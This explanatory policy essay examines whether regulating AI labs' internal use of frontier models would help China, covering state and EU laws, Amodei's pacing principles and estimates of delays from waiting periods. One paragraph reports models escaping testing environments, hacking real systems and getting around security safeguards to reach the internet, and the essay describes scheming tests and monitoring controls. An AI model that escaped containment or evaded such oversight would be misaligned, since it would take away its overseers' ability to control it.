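# Would regulating AI companies' internal use of frontier models help rivals or drive research abroad?

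## What is internal use of frontier AI, and what would overseeing it involve?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build such models and use their newest ones in-house, often before customers get access. Internal use means a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before public release or without one. Much of the literature calls this "internal deployment". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must already be performing tasks and producing value, which separates internal use from the development that precedes it.

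Most AI rules apply when a model is released to customers or the public. California, New York and the European Union have begun to cover what happens before release, and in November 2026 the head of Anthropic asked for a law that would let a government stop a training run. These are very different kinds of oversight, and arguments about how they affect competition between countries often go wrong by treating them as the same.

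### What companies do with unreleased models

The most familiar use is writing software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies, and Kwon and Casper cite his earlier estimate of about 90 per cent for Anthropic. The companies also want models to do research by designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set internal goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

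Much of that research goes into the next model. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, ranges from coding help to full automation, and by late 2026 the companies were partway along that range. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, thought models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might be able to in the near future.

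Companies use the same models for defence. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and its own models found many of them. Internal use can also affect the public directly. Kwon and Casper give the example of Elon Musk's plan for the model Grok to read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content.

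Stix and colleagues argue that a company might keep its best model for internal use, even though customers would pay for it, because the model could do some of the work of the company's AI researchers, whose labour is the scarcest and most valuable it has. Automating some of that labour lets a company improve its next model faster, and the company furthest ahead gains the most. They expect that some advanced systems will only ever be used internally, but acknowledge that outsiders know very little about such use.

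The model a company uses internally also differs from the one its customers use, even when both share the same underlying system. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request. Internal models may be able to read proprietary code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems, and employees may be able to rewrite the models' instructions. Outsiders see none of this, so regulators depend on the company for almost everything they know about an internal model, whereas they can learn about a released model from user complaints, press coverage and independent research.

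A rule that takes effect only at release comes too late for accidents that happen before it, such as those reported in 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

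### From light oversight to heavy

Light oversight requires companies to assess and document their work, report on it, and give evaluators access, but doesn't let regulators delay or forbid it. Heavy oversight can delay, cap or block internal use or training. The measures below run roughly from lightest to heaviest.

In a published safety framework, a company explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it will apply when it finds them. Several companies wrote one before any law required it. Stix and colleagues recommend that these frameworks explicitly cover internal use, with tests for "scheming" (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) before that use begins. A duty to publish a framework cannot delay work unless the framework commits the company to hold a model back, and the company decides whether to make that commitment and when it applies.

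A rule that companies must report their risk assessments demands more, because they have to tell a regulator what they found. Staff can write the report while the model is in use, so the rule need not cause delay. It can do so, however, if the law requires a company to finish the assessment before it starts using the model. A legislator who wants light oversight therefore has to consider when the assessment is due as well as what it must cover.

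Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, so they cannot delay ordinary work, but they also give the regulator no view of the months of normal operation beforehand.

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company. Other industries have long had similar arrangements. Kwon and Casper note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities with real-time access to monitoring data. Anthropic has let in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to Johnson. Evaluators take up staff time and see secrets, but they cannot delay work unless a statute gives their findings added force. Without such a statute, embedding evaluators is the most intrusive of the light measures.

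Two bills that both require outside testing could affect a company quite differently, depending on whether it may keep using the model internally during the tests. If it may, the tests take effort but don't delay its work. If the model has to pass before internal use begins, each test delays that use by at least as long as the test takes, and a failed test delays it further.

A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a new model may not be used to improve later models. Its only purpose is delay, so it counts as heavy even if it is short. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence) that researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one.

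Caps on research compute, by contrast, slow all of a company's capabilities research without stopping it. Compute is the chips and computing time used to train and run models, and a company that can use only a limited amount for this research has to run fewer or smaller experiments for as long as the cap lasts.

The strictest measure is a power to block a training run or a model's internal use until the authority is satisfied, which could delay work indefinitely. Anthropic has already done something similar voluntarily. It delayed the "full internal deployment" of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls, Johnson reports. It also moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. A company can lift a pause it imposed on itself, but under a statute it would have to persuade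 the authority first.

This order ranks legal powers, and the delays they cause may rank differently. A two-week waiting period could delay a lab less than a badly run testing programme. A blocking power that officials never use might cause almost no delay, though labs would still face some uncertainty in planning around it.

### What the law requires already

Three sets of rules matter most here. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out how its signatories are to comply. The table shows the duties relevant to internal use, as Kwon and Casper described them in January 2026.

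| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is internal use covered? | Yes, in specific duties | Yes, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Probably, once a company puts a system into service for its own use |
| Regular disclosure to the regulator | Confidential summary of internal-use risk assessments every quarter | Same | High-level safety framework; detailed model report only when the model goes on the market |
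| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | Duty runs through the model's whole life, released or not |
| Who decides that a changed model needs new disclosure or assessment? | The company, by its own published criteria | Same | The company, when it has reasonable grounds to think its earlier safety case no longer holds |

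The two state acts treat internal use almost identically. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so they require public transparency reports only when a model is released outside the company. Separate rules require large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. These developers must also review their assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". Neither act defines "extensively", so a developer can choose the reading that suits it, such as one based on the number of employees using the model, the hours of use or how far the company relies on the results.

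The EU AI Act covers internal use less directly. It applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its recitals treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into such a system. The Act exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think a company using AI to speed up its commercial model development should not qualify for this exemption. Their reading is plausible, but they also say key boundaries of the Act remain untested.

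They group the weaknesses of all these rules into three gaps. The first is the uncertain scope just described. The second is that companies assess their systems periodically, but the systems change all the time. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then spends February training it further on company data and connecting it to new tools. By March it may be a substantially different system, yet the company has no duty to disclose the changes between regular reports if it judged each one too small to matter. The third is that state regulators lack information. They receive summaries without the underlying test data, and neither act provides an independent way to check those summaries. New York does at least require large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, so officials know whom to ask. California has no register, but it protects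 some whistleblowers, which New York's act does not.

The duties on internal use that Kwon and Casper describe are light, which matters for the dispute over competition. None of them lets an official delay a company's in-house work. New York's registration rule comes closest because it applies before development starts, but it requires only a filing, not approval. Even the tougher federal bill they examine, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would not let officials delay this work. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and it would forbid deployment by companies that refuse. But it defines deployment as access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover a model that stays in-house.

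### Amodei's five principles

A much heavier proposal has come from inside the industry. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, admit embedded evaluators, observe a speed limit meant to stop recursive self-improvement from becoming fully automatic, and hold back models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier. The principles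 would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Light oversight would include risk assessments and embedded evaluators. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that a company would have to assess every frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally, because an internal model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as a released one. The company would also disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. Tying the duty to the start of training or use would settle much of the argument over what counts as "extensive". Like bank examiners, the evaluators would work inside the company and check that its safety practices operate as it describes them, providing the independent check that the state laws lack. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI chief executives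 signed, advocates similar steps.

The testing principle amounts to heavy oversight. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and the government could block a release or an internal training run based on the results. Parekh says Amodei wants a defined administrative process for this, to guard against arbitrary or secretive decisions.

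Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei likens the wait to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment in full and argues that it is far too weak. The commitment bars the new model from "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Parekh notes that safety and security work may still use the model, so somebody has to decide which kind of research each project is. That may be harder than checking how long the company has waited, because the same experiment can serve both purposes.

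The last principle, pacing the frontier, would have a qualified agency block the training or deployment of models that reach set capability levels without matching gains in safety and security. Amodei had also considered a cap on research compute, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap only slows it down. Parekh judges that the pacing and testing principles together would amount to something close to a licence to train, even where no danger is imminent.

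Amodei presents his scheme as a minimum. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and rejects the idea that compliance should shield a company from liability for harm, as *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows. In an essay published the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Parekh observes that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Their proposal therefore cannot yet be placed on the scale from light to heavy oversight.

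Even Amodei says that halting AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Opponents of regulation extend that worry to much milder measures, such as oversight of internal use. They argue that this oversight would slow domestic labs while rivals abroad, above all in China, caught up or pulled ahead. They also argue that companies would move the research itself, with its staff or computing, to a country with laxer rules.

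## Why do opponents say oversight would help China?

The argument rests on four premises, and different evidence bears on each.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Oversight slows domestic labs | How long tests, reports and waiting periods hold up research, and how much money and staff time they take |
| Rivals do not slow down by as much | What Chinese authorities require of their own labs, and how far those labs depend on American models |
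| The lead is small enough for the difference to matter | Comparisons of the two countries' models, chips and computing power |
| Losing the lead would do serious harm | Military, cyber and economic uses of the best models, and how quickly a follower can match them |

The argument works only if all four premises hold. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and a new rule delays them by two months. If Chinese labs also lose a month, because they have fewer new American models to learn from, the lead shrinks to five months. An opponent of the rule then has to explain why a five-month lead is so much worse than a six-month one. If the rule delays nobody, the argument fails whatever the size of the lead.

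The first premise is much easier to defend for strong oversight, such as a waiting period or a blocking power, than for light oversight. Relocation would also affect the outcome, since one country would lose the research and another would gain it, but whether companies would actually move is a separate question.

### Who makes the argument

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted a need for some regulation but named no rule. In a post the next day, he described a "conspiracy" against AI and data centres and added that "the only one that is happy about it is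 China" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). He rejected "globalist" control of the technology at the United Nations on 22 September (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). In these remarks, Trump asserts that America leads and that the lead matters, but he doesn't explain how any particular rule would slow a lab.

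David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, joined Trump that weekend in defending minimal regulation, as Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) report in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*. But Sacks replied to the AI chiefs that they could simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. That reply is hard to reconcile with the China argument, because if slowing down would let China win the race, it would do so whether the companies slowed down by law or by choice.

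House Speaker Mike Johnson took a milder line. Superville and Tang quote him as wanting "some guardrails, some safety measures", as long as the country kept its edge over China, which he called a national security threat. Others want to override state AI laws, a policy known as preemption. A 2025 attempt would have stopped states from regulating AI without putting any federal law in place of theirs, according to Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes. The White House has since proposed a national framework that would preempt state laws and create no new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents. California and New York impose the main American duties on internal use, so a broad enough override could remove them even if nobody in the debate had mentioned internal use.

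Among the companies, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has made the most specific claim. In August 2026 he wrote that a policy slowing American model releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership while foreign models raced ahead. Douglas (2026), who considers Amodei's warning serious but his remedy unacceptable, quotes Zuckerberg in the opinion piece *AI: Between Two Monsters*. Zuckerberg's claim is about releases, however, and a quarterly report on a model used only inside the company would not delay any release.

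The administration's conduct suggests that it objects more to delay and compulsion than to scrutiny. On 29 September, two weeks after his post about the conspiracy, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was also considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it did, the government that most forcefully cites the race with China would be imposing something close to light oversight.

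Sceptics have said much less about internal use itself. Ben Lorica, a technology writer who thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely and would rather rely on existing laws, is one who has discussed it. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) finds it practical, at least in principle, to make labs evaluate internal models before using them to develop their successors, though he asks who would set the criteria. He would also require labs to report serious incidents involving internal models. He is less convinced by proposals that a model should spend three to nine months in public use before it can do internal research. His objection is that public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a lab's training systems, which has nothing to do with China. He does worry about competition when discussing coordinated slowdowns, but he still thinks short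 delays for safety testing are a reasonable compromise.

### Why internal use sharpens the argument

Restricting a lab's internal use of a model slows its research in a way that delaying the model's release does not. If a regulator keeps a finished model from customers for a month, the company loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. If the regulator keeps it from the researchers, the next model falls behind schedule, though customers may notice nothing at first. That next model is then late to start helping with the one after it.

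Anthropic, which favours regulation, gives the clearest account of this process in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. The paper explains that a lab with more compute can run more experiments and so find more algorithmic improvements, which are methods that get better results from the same chips. Recursive self-improvement speeds up this cycle. An advantage in compute becomes an advantage in methods, and eventually a durable lead. An opponent of oversight can accept this account and point out that a rule on internal use would interfere at the stage where the lead grows.

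How much oversight would interfere depends on the rule. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which implies that a lab would progress at roughly half its present speed if its researchers lost all AI assistance. Of the measures on the scale from light to heavy, only a blocking power would do that, and only if officials used it against every model. During a waiting period, researchers would still have the previous model, but unlike a single late release, a standing rule would slow them again with each new generation.

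Opponents' argument assumes that rivals would not slow down by as much as American labs. One common reply is that Chinese labs follow American ones through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports a comparison with a speedboat pulling a water skier, who slows down when the boat does. This reply works less well for in-house models. A Chinese lab can distil only from models whose outputs it can get, and those models would stay on the market while a waiting period delayed work on the next one. Chinese labs would slow down eventually, when American releases began to come later, but until then a Chinese lab free to use its own best model in research would be catching up.

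### What supporters of regulation concede

Amodei accepts much of the argument. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he called the objection that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". His September 2026 essay had already rejected a halt because he feared it would leave AI to authoritarian powers, a reason he repeated in November. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage where Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world. Amodei argues that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their models, which he says American companies are carefully preventing, and that if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

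Amodei therefore concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. He hopes that slowing down might give safety research "an extra year or two". In May, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", and thought that Washington could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chip exports and disrupting distillation. So unless China slows down too, the United States would have to lengthen its lead before it could slow down for as long as Amodei hopes. Douglas doubts that it can, because smugglers move chips despite the controls, Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, and spies can steal models.

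Anthropic has long focused its case on chips. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. People who share this view can consistently support moderate oversight. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimates that America's advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If so, a rule that delays American companies by a few weeks matters less than a decision about what Nvidia may sell. Mowshowitz takes a similar position, agreeing with Amodei that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

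People who want a treaty may also want America to stay ahead. Beall (2025) told a House committee that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived" and that America should be open to a narrow dialogue with China about it. Beall also promised that America would out-compete Beijing commercially and militarily. Anthropic argues that a narrow lead is bad for safety, because companies that see a rival close behind will skip precautions and governments will hesitate to require them.

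### What would it mean to win?

Both sides most often take for granted the premise that losing the lead would do serious harm. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the rest of the case more than he demonstrates it. Different countries can lead in benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing or the number of factories and hospitals that use AI. Bauschard would count a lead as important only if it gives one side a material capability that changes what it can do to the other. The advantage must work outside a benchmark, be one the other side cannot counter, and survive the next model release. Even with a better model, fielding drones still requires people to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and organise the military units.

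Bauschard also argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself, because it warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that the same systems will obey the state that built them. This criticism applies directly to internal use. If a lab loses control of a model that is building its successor, a six-month lead is of little use to the lab's government, so oversight that prevents this would protect the lead. Bauschard adds that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it came to believe that an overwhelming American advantage was near.

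Advocates of racing do not agree on the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological edge large enough for "complete world domination". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* compares this with Amodei's "robust military superiority" and with the "decisive economic and military advantage" of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and treats all three as equivalent. The differences seem to matter, though. The United States has been militarily superior for decades without dominating the world, and a lead large enough for military superiority may be far too small for world domination.

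Aschenbrenner makes the boldest case that a lead would be decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he argues that automated research and robot labour could raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year. Within a decade at most, the leaders' economies would dwarf those of the countries behind them, and they would have the factories to build billions of drones. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year would grow nearly fourteenfold in ten years, far outgrowing one that grew at 3 per cent. But a rival that started from the same size and began the same growth six months later would stay only about 12 per cent smaller. A lead of months would be decisive only if the leader used those months to do something the follower could not undo, or if the gap in technology kept widening.

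Anthropic's *2028* offers a better answer to Bauschard because it names a capability. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and chain them into attacks without human help. Using it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, *2028* argues, the Chinese government would have had first access and could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. This comes close to the kind of gap Bauschard asks for, because the capability works outside a benchmark and doesn't need new factories. A lead of a few months would matter, because attackers could use the flaws until defenders found and repaired them.

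The paper's military claim is weaker. It says that a state could field a new ability in targeting or swarm coordination within weeks. That may be true of software for existing drones, but the claim leaves out the manufacturing that Bauschard describes. Anthropic does reject the idea of a finish line. It describes a continuing contest over the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. It ranks intelligence first but allows that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

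Several opponents of regulation also think adoption matters a great deal in the AI race. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, defines leading in AI as innovation plus global adoption, and expects the country that achieves both fastest to win. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025) predicts that whoever uses the technology most effectively will win, and that building the best model first probably won't be decisive. The more the race depends on adoption, the less the China argument applies to internal use, because a rule about how Anthropic or OpenAI uses an unreleased model has little effect on how many factories in Ohio or ministries in Jakarta run on American AI.

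### Who stands to gain

Both sides have money at stake. Sacks is a technology investor, and Zuckerberg's company, Meta, builds the models whose release he does not want delayed. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* that shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers fell by more than 3 per cent on the Monday after the AI chiefs endorsed a slowdown, because slower development might mean fewer data centres. Meta's shares rose, though, so investors evidently did not think a slowdown would hurt every AI company.

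Anthropic's position serves its own interests at least as well. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to go public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. The export controls Anthropic recommends would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Vice President JD Vance called the labs' proposals a "Trojan horse" for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. An opinion piece in the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, accused Anthropic of exploiting genuine fears about China to win rules that only it could navigate.

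Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, gave Roytburg a more careful version of the charge. Large labs can afford safety teams, lawyers and compliance staff, so rules written with their help could protect them from smaller competitors. Amodei's principles would partly address this by applying only at or near the frontier, which would spare small companies. But Luria's point also weakens the claim that oversight helps China. America's lead in the most capable models depends on a few very large companies. If they can absorb compliance costs as easily as Luria thinks, the expense is unlikely to slow them down, so opponents have to base the China argument on lost time.

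## How much time would oversight cost a lab?

An oversight requirement slows a lab only if research has to wait for it. Research can normally continue while a lab files reports or hosts embedded evaluators, but it has to stop for waiting periods and approvals. Estimating the lost time requires knowing how often reporting and evaluation also end up halting research, and how much research a lab loses during each halt.

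### When a parallel duty causes delay

Any delay would most likely come from the deadline for a risk assessment. If a lab finishes training a model on 1 March and the assessment takes three weeks, a law that requires the assessment by the end of the quarter lets researchers use the model immediately. A law that requires it before first use makes them wait until 22 March, even if the requirement is otherwise light. That wait would in one way be stricter than the one Amodei proposes, because it would also keep the model from the lab's safety and security teams. The lab could shorten it by testing unfinished versions of the model during training and then repeating only the tests whose results might have changed.

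Amodei's principle would require companies to complete assessments "each time they commence training or internal deployment", as quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. That could mean before they start or at about the same time. An assessment due before training would probably delay a lab less than one due before internal use, because the lab could write it while preparing the data and code that a large run needs anyway.

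Parallel duties can also take computing power from research. In August 2026 OpenAI began requiring automated monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the computing used to run the monitored models. A lab with no spare chips could therefore do about 17 per cent less of the monitored work. A law requiring such monitoring would slow a lab that had none, but it would add little overhead for OpenAI, which already does it.

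When the same system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The delay depends on how many alarms are false and how quickly staff can resolve them.

Delays from approvals are harder to estimate because they have no fixed length. Lifland supports giving the government power to block training and internal use, but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Two competent assessors could disagree about the same model, which would delay the research until they resolved it. A lab can plan around a 14-day wait much more easily than around a delay of unknown length.

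### The cost of one wait

A 14-day wait doesn't cost a lab 14 days of research, because its researchers still have the previous model. Let s0 be the factor by which the old model speeds up research, compared with having no AI at all, and s1 the same factor for the new model. During a wait of d days, the lab does as much research as it would have done in d × s0 days without AI. With the new model it would have done d × s1 days' worth, so the shortfall is d × (s1 − s0). Once the wait ends, the lab works at speed s1, and the shortfall in days at the new pace is:

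d × (s1 − s0) / s1 = d × (1 − s0/s1)

Suppose a lab must wait 14 days before using a new model. As an illustration, say the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as unaided work, and the new one makes it twice as fast. During the wait, the lab does the equivalent of 21 days of unaided research instead of 28. It would need 3.5 days with the new model to do the missing 7 days' worth.

The time a lab loses depends on how much better the new model is than the old one. If the two are almost equally useful, the lab loses little time even if the wait is long. In the formula, s0 is at least 1 as long as the old model doesn't slow research down, so a lab whose new model doubles its speed can lose at most half the length of the wait. The table applies the formula to the waits under discussion, again with illustrative speeds.

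| Length of wait | Days lost if speed rises from 1.5 to 2 times | Days lost if the old model gives no help and the new one doubles speed | Days lost if the old model gives no help and the new one quadruples speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 60 days | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 90 days | 22.5 | 45 | 67.5 |

Delays add up over successive models but don't multiply. If each model takes a certain amount of research to produce, and each improves on the last by the same proportion, one 14-day wait makes the next model 3.5 days late. The lab is 7 days behind after two waits and 21 days behind after six. A late model starts helping with research late, so the rest of the schedule moves back by the same number of days.

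The total delay can still grow quickly if models start to improve faster, because each wait then holds up more progress and there are more waits in a year. At the extreme, a new model could produce its successor in less than 14 days. The lab would then spend the whole cycle waiting, and its pace would depend more on the length of the wait than on the quality of the model. A wait that matters little in 2026 could therefore hold a lab back a great deal later. Amodei's speed limit is meant for roughly this situation.

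The formula treats the old model as a slower version of the new one, but the new one may be able to do things the old one can't do at any speed. In that case, the lab would lose more time than the formula implies. On the other hand, researchers who know when the wait will end can lose less time by doing other work first and saving the jobs that most need the new model. The wait may also matter less where a project is short of chips, because a more capable model may not get its experiments finished much sooner.

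### How much faster is research with an internal model?

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI suggests that s1 is near 2. *When AI builds itself* reports a higher figure from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

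In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. This is the most striking figure but the least useful for estimating how much time oversight would cost a lab. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity much better than quality. Some of the extra code also went into jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for instance, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they clearly didn't speed up development of the next model by four years.

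Faster coding also shifts the bottleneck to other work. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as fast as the models write it, and staff have more ideas than they can pursue. This is an example of Amdahl's law from computing, by which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI makes two-thirds of the work on a 12-week research project four times as fast and doesn't change the rest, the first part takes two weeks and the rest still takes four, so the project goes only twice as fast overall. Something like this could explain why employees report a fourfold gain while METR finds a roughly twofold gain in the models' progress.

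All these figures compare using a model with using no AI, but how much a wait would slow a lab depends on how the new model compares with the previous one. There is less evidence on that. In one test, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and those from Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. When the company repeated the test on moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

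Gains were larger on a test of narrower skills. Anthropic asks each new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic warns against treating these results as real-world training speedups, because they depend on how much the starting code can be improved.

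Neither test gives a value for s0/s1. They suggest that models a few months apart can differ a lot on parts of the research process, so an opponent of waiting periods could reasonably argue that the assumed rise from 1.5 to 2 is too small. But even if we make the implausibly large assumption that the old model gives no help and the new one quadruples research speed, a single 14-day wait delays research by 10.5 days. A much larger delay would require waits for many successive models.

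### Estimates over many models

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has simulated how much a waiting period would slow a lab. The simulation includes the feedback from recursive self-improvement, which a waiting period weakens by making researchers use an older model. Lifland, who works on the project, reports how long a wait would delay two milestones: an AI as good as the top human researchers at AI research, which would fully automate that research, and an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

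| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These numbers are much larger than 3.5 days because the rule applies repeatedly. In the estimate for a 60 to 90 day wait, Lifland assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, and calls this assumption generous. Under such a rule, a lab could never use its latest model for capabilities research. Suppose, for illustration, that the wait was 14 days and AI-assisted research speed doubled every six months. Research with a model two weeks out of date would then be about 5 per cent slower than with the latest one, which over a year would delay the lab by about 19 days.

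Amodei's proposed law is narrower, since it would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A lab might improve its models in small steps and argue that no single step was significant. Unless the regulator measured improvement over several steps, the real delay could fall well below the estimates. The delay could also exceed them, because the proposal would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially.

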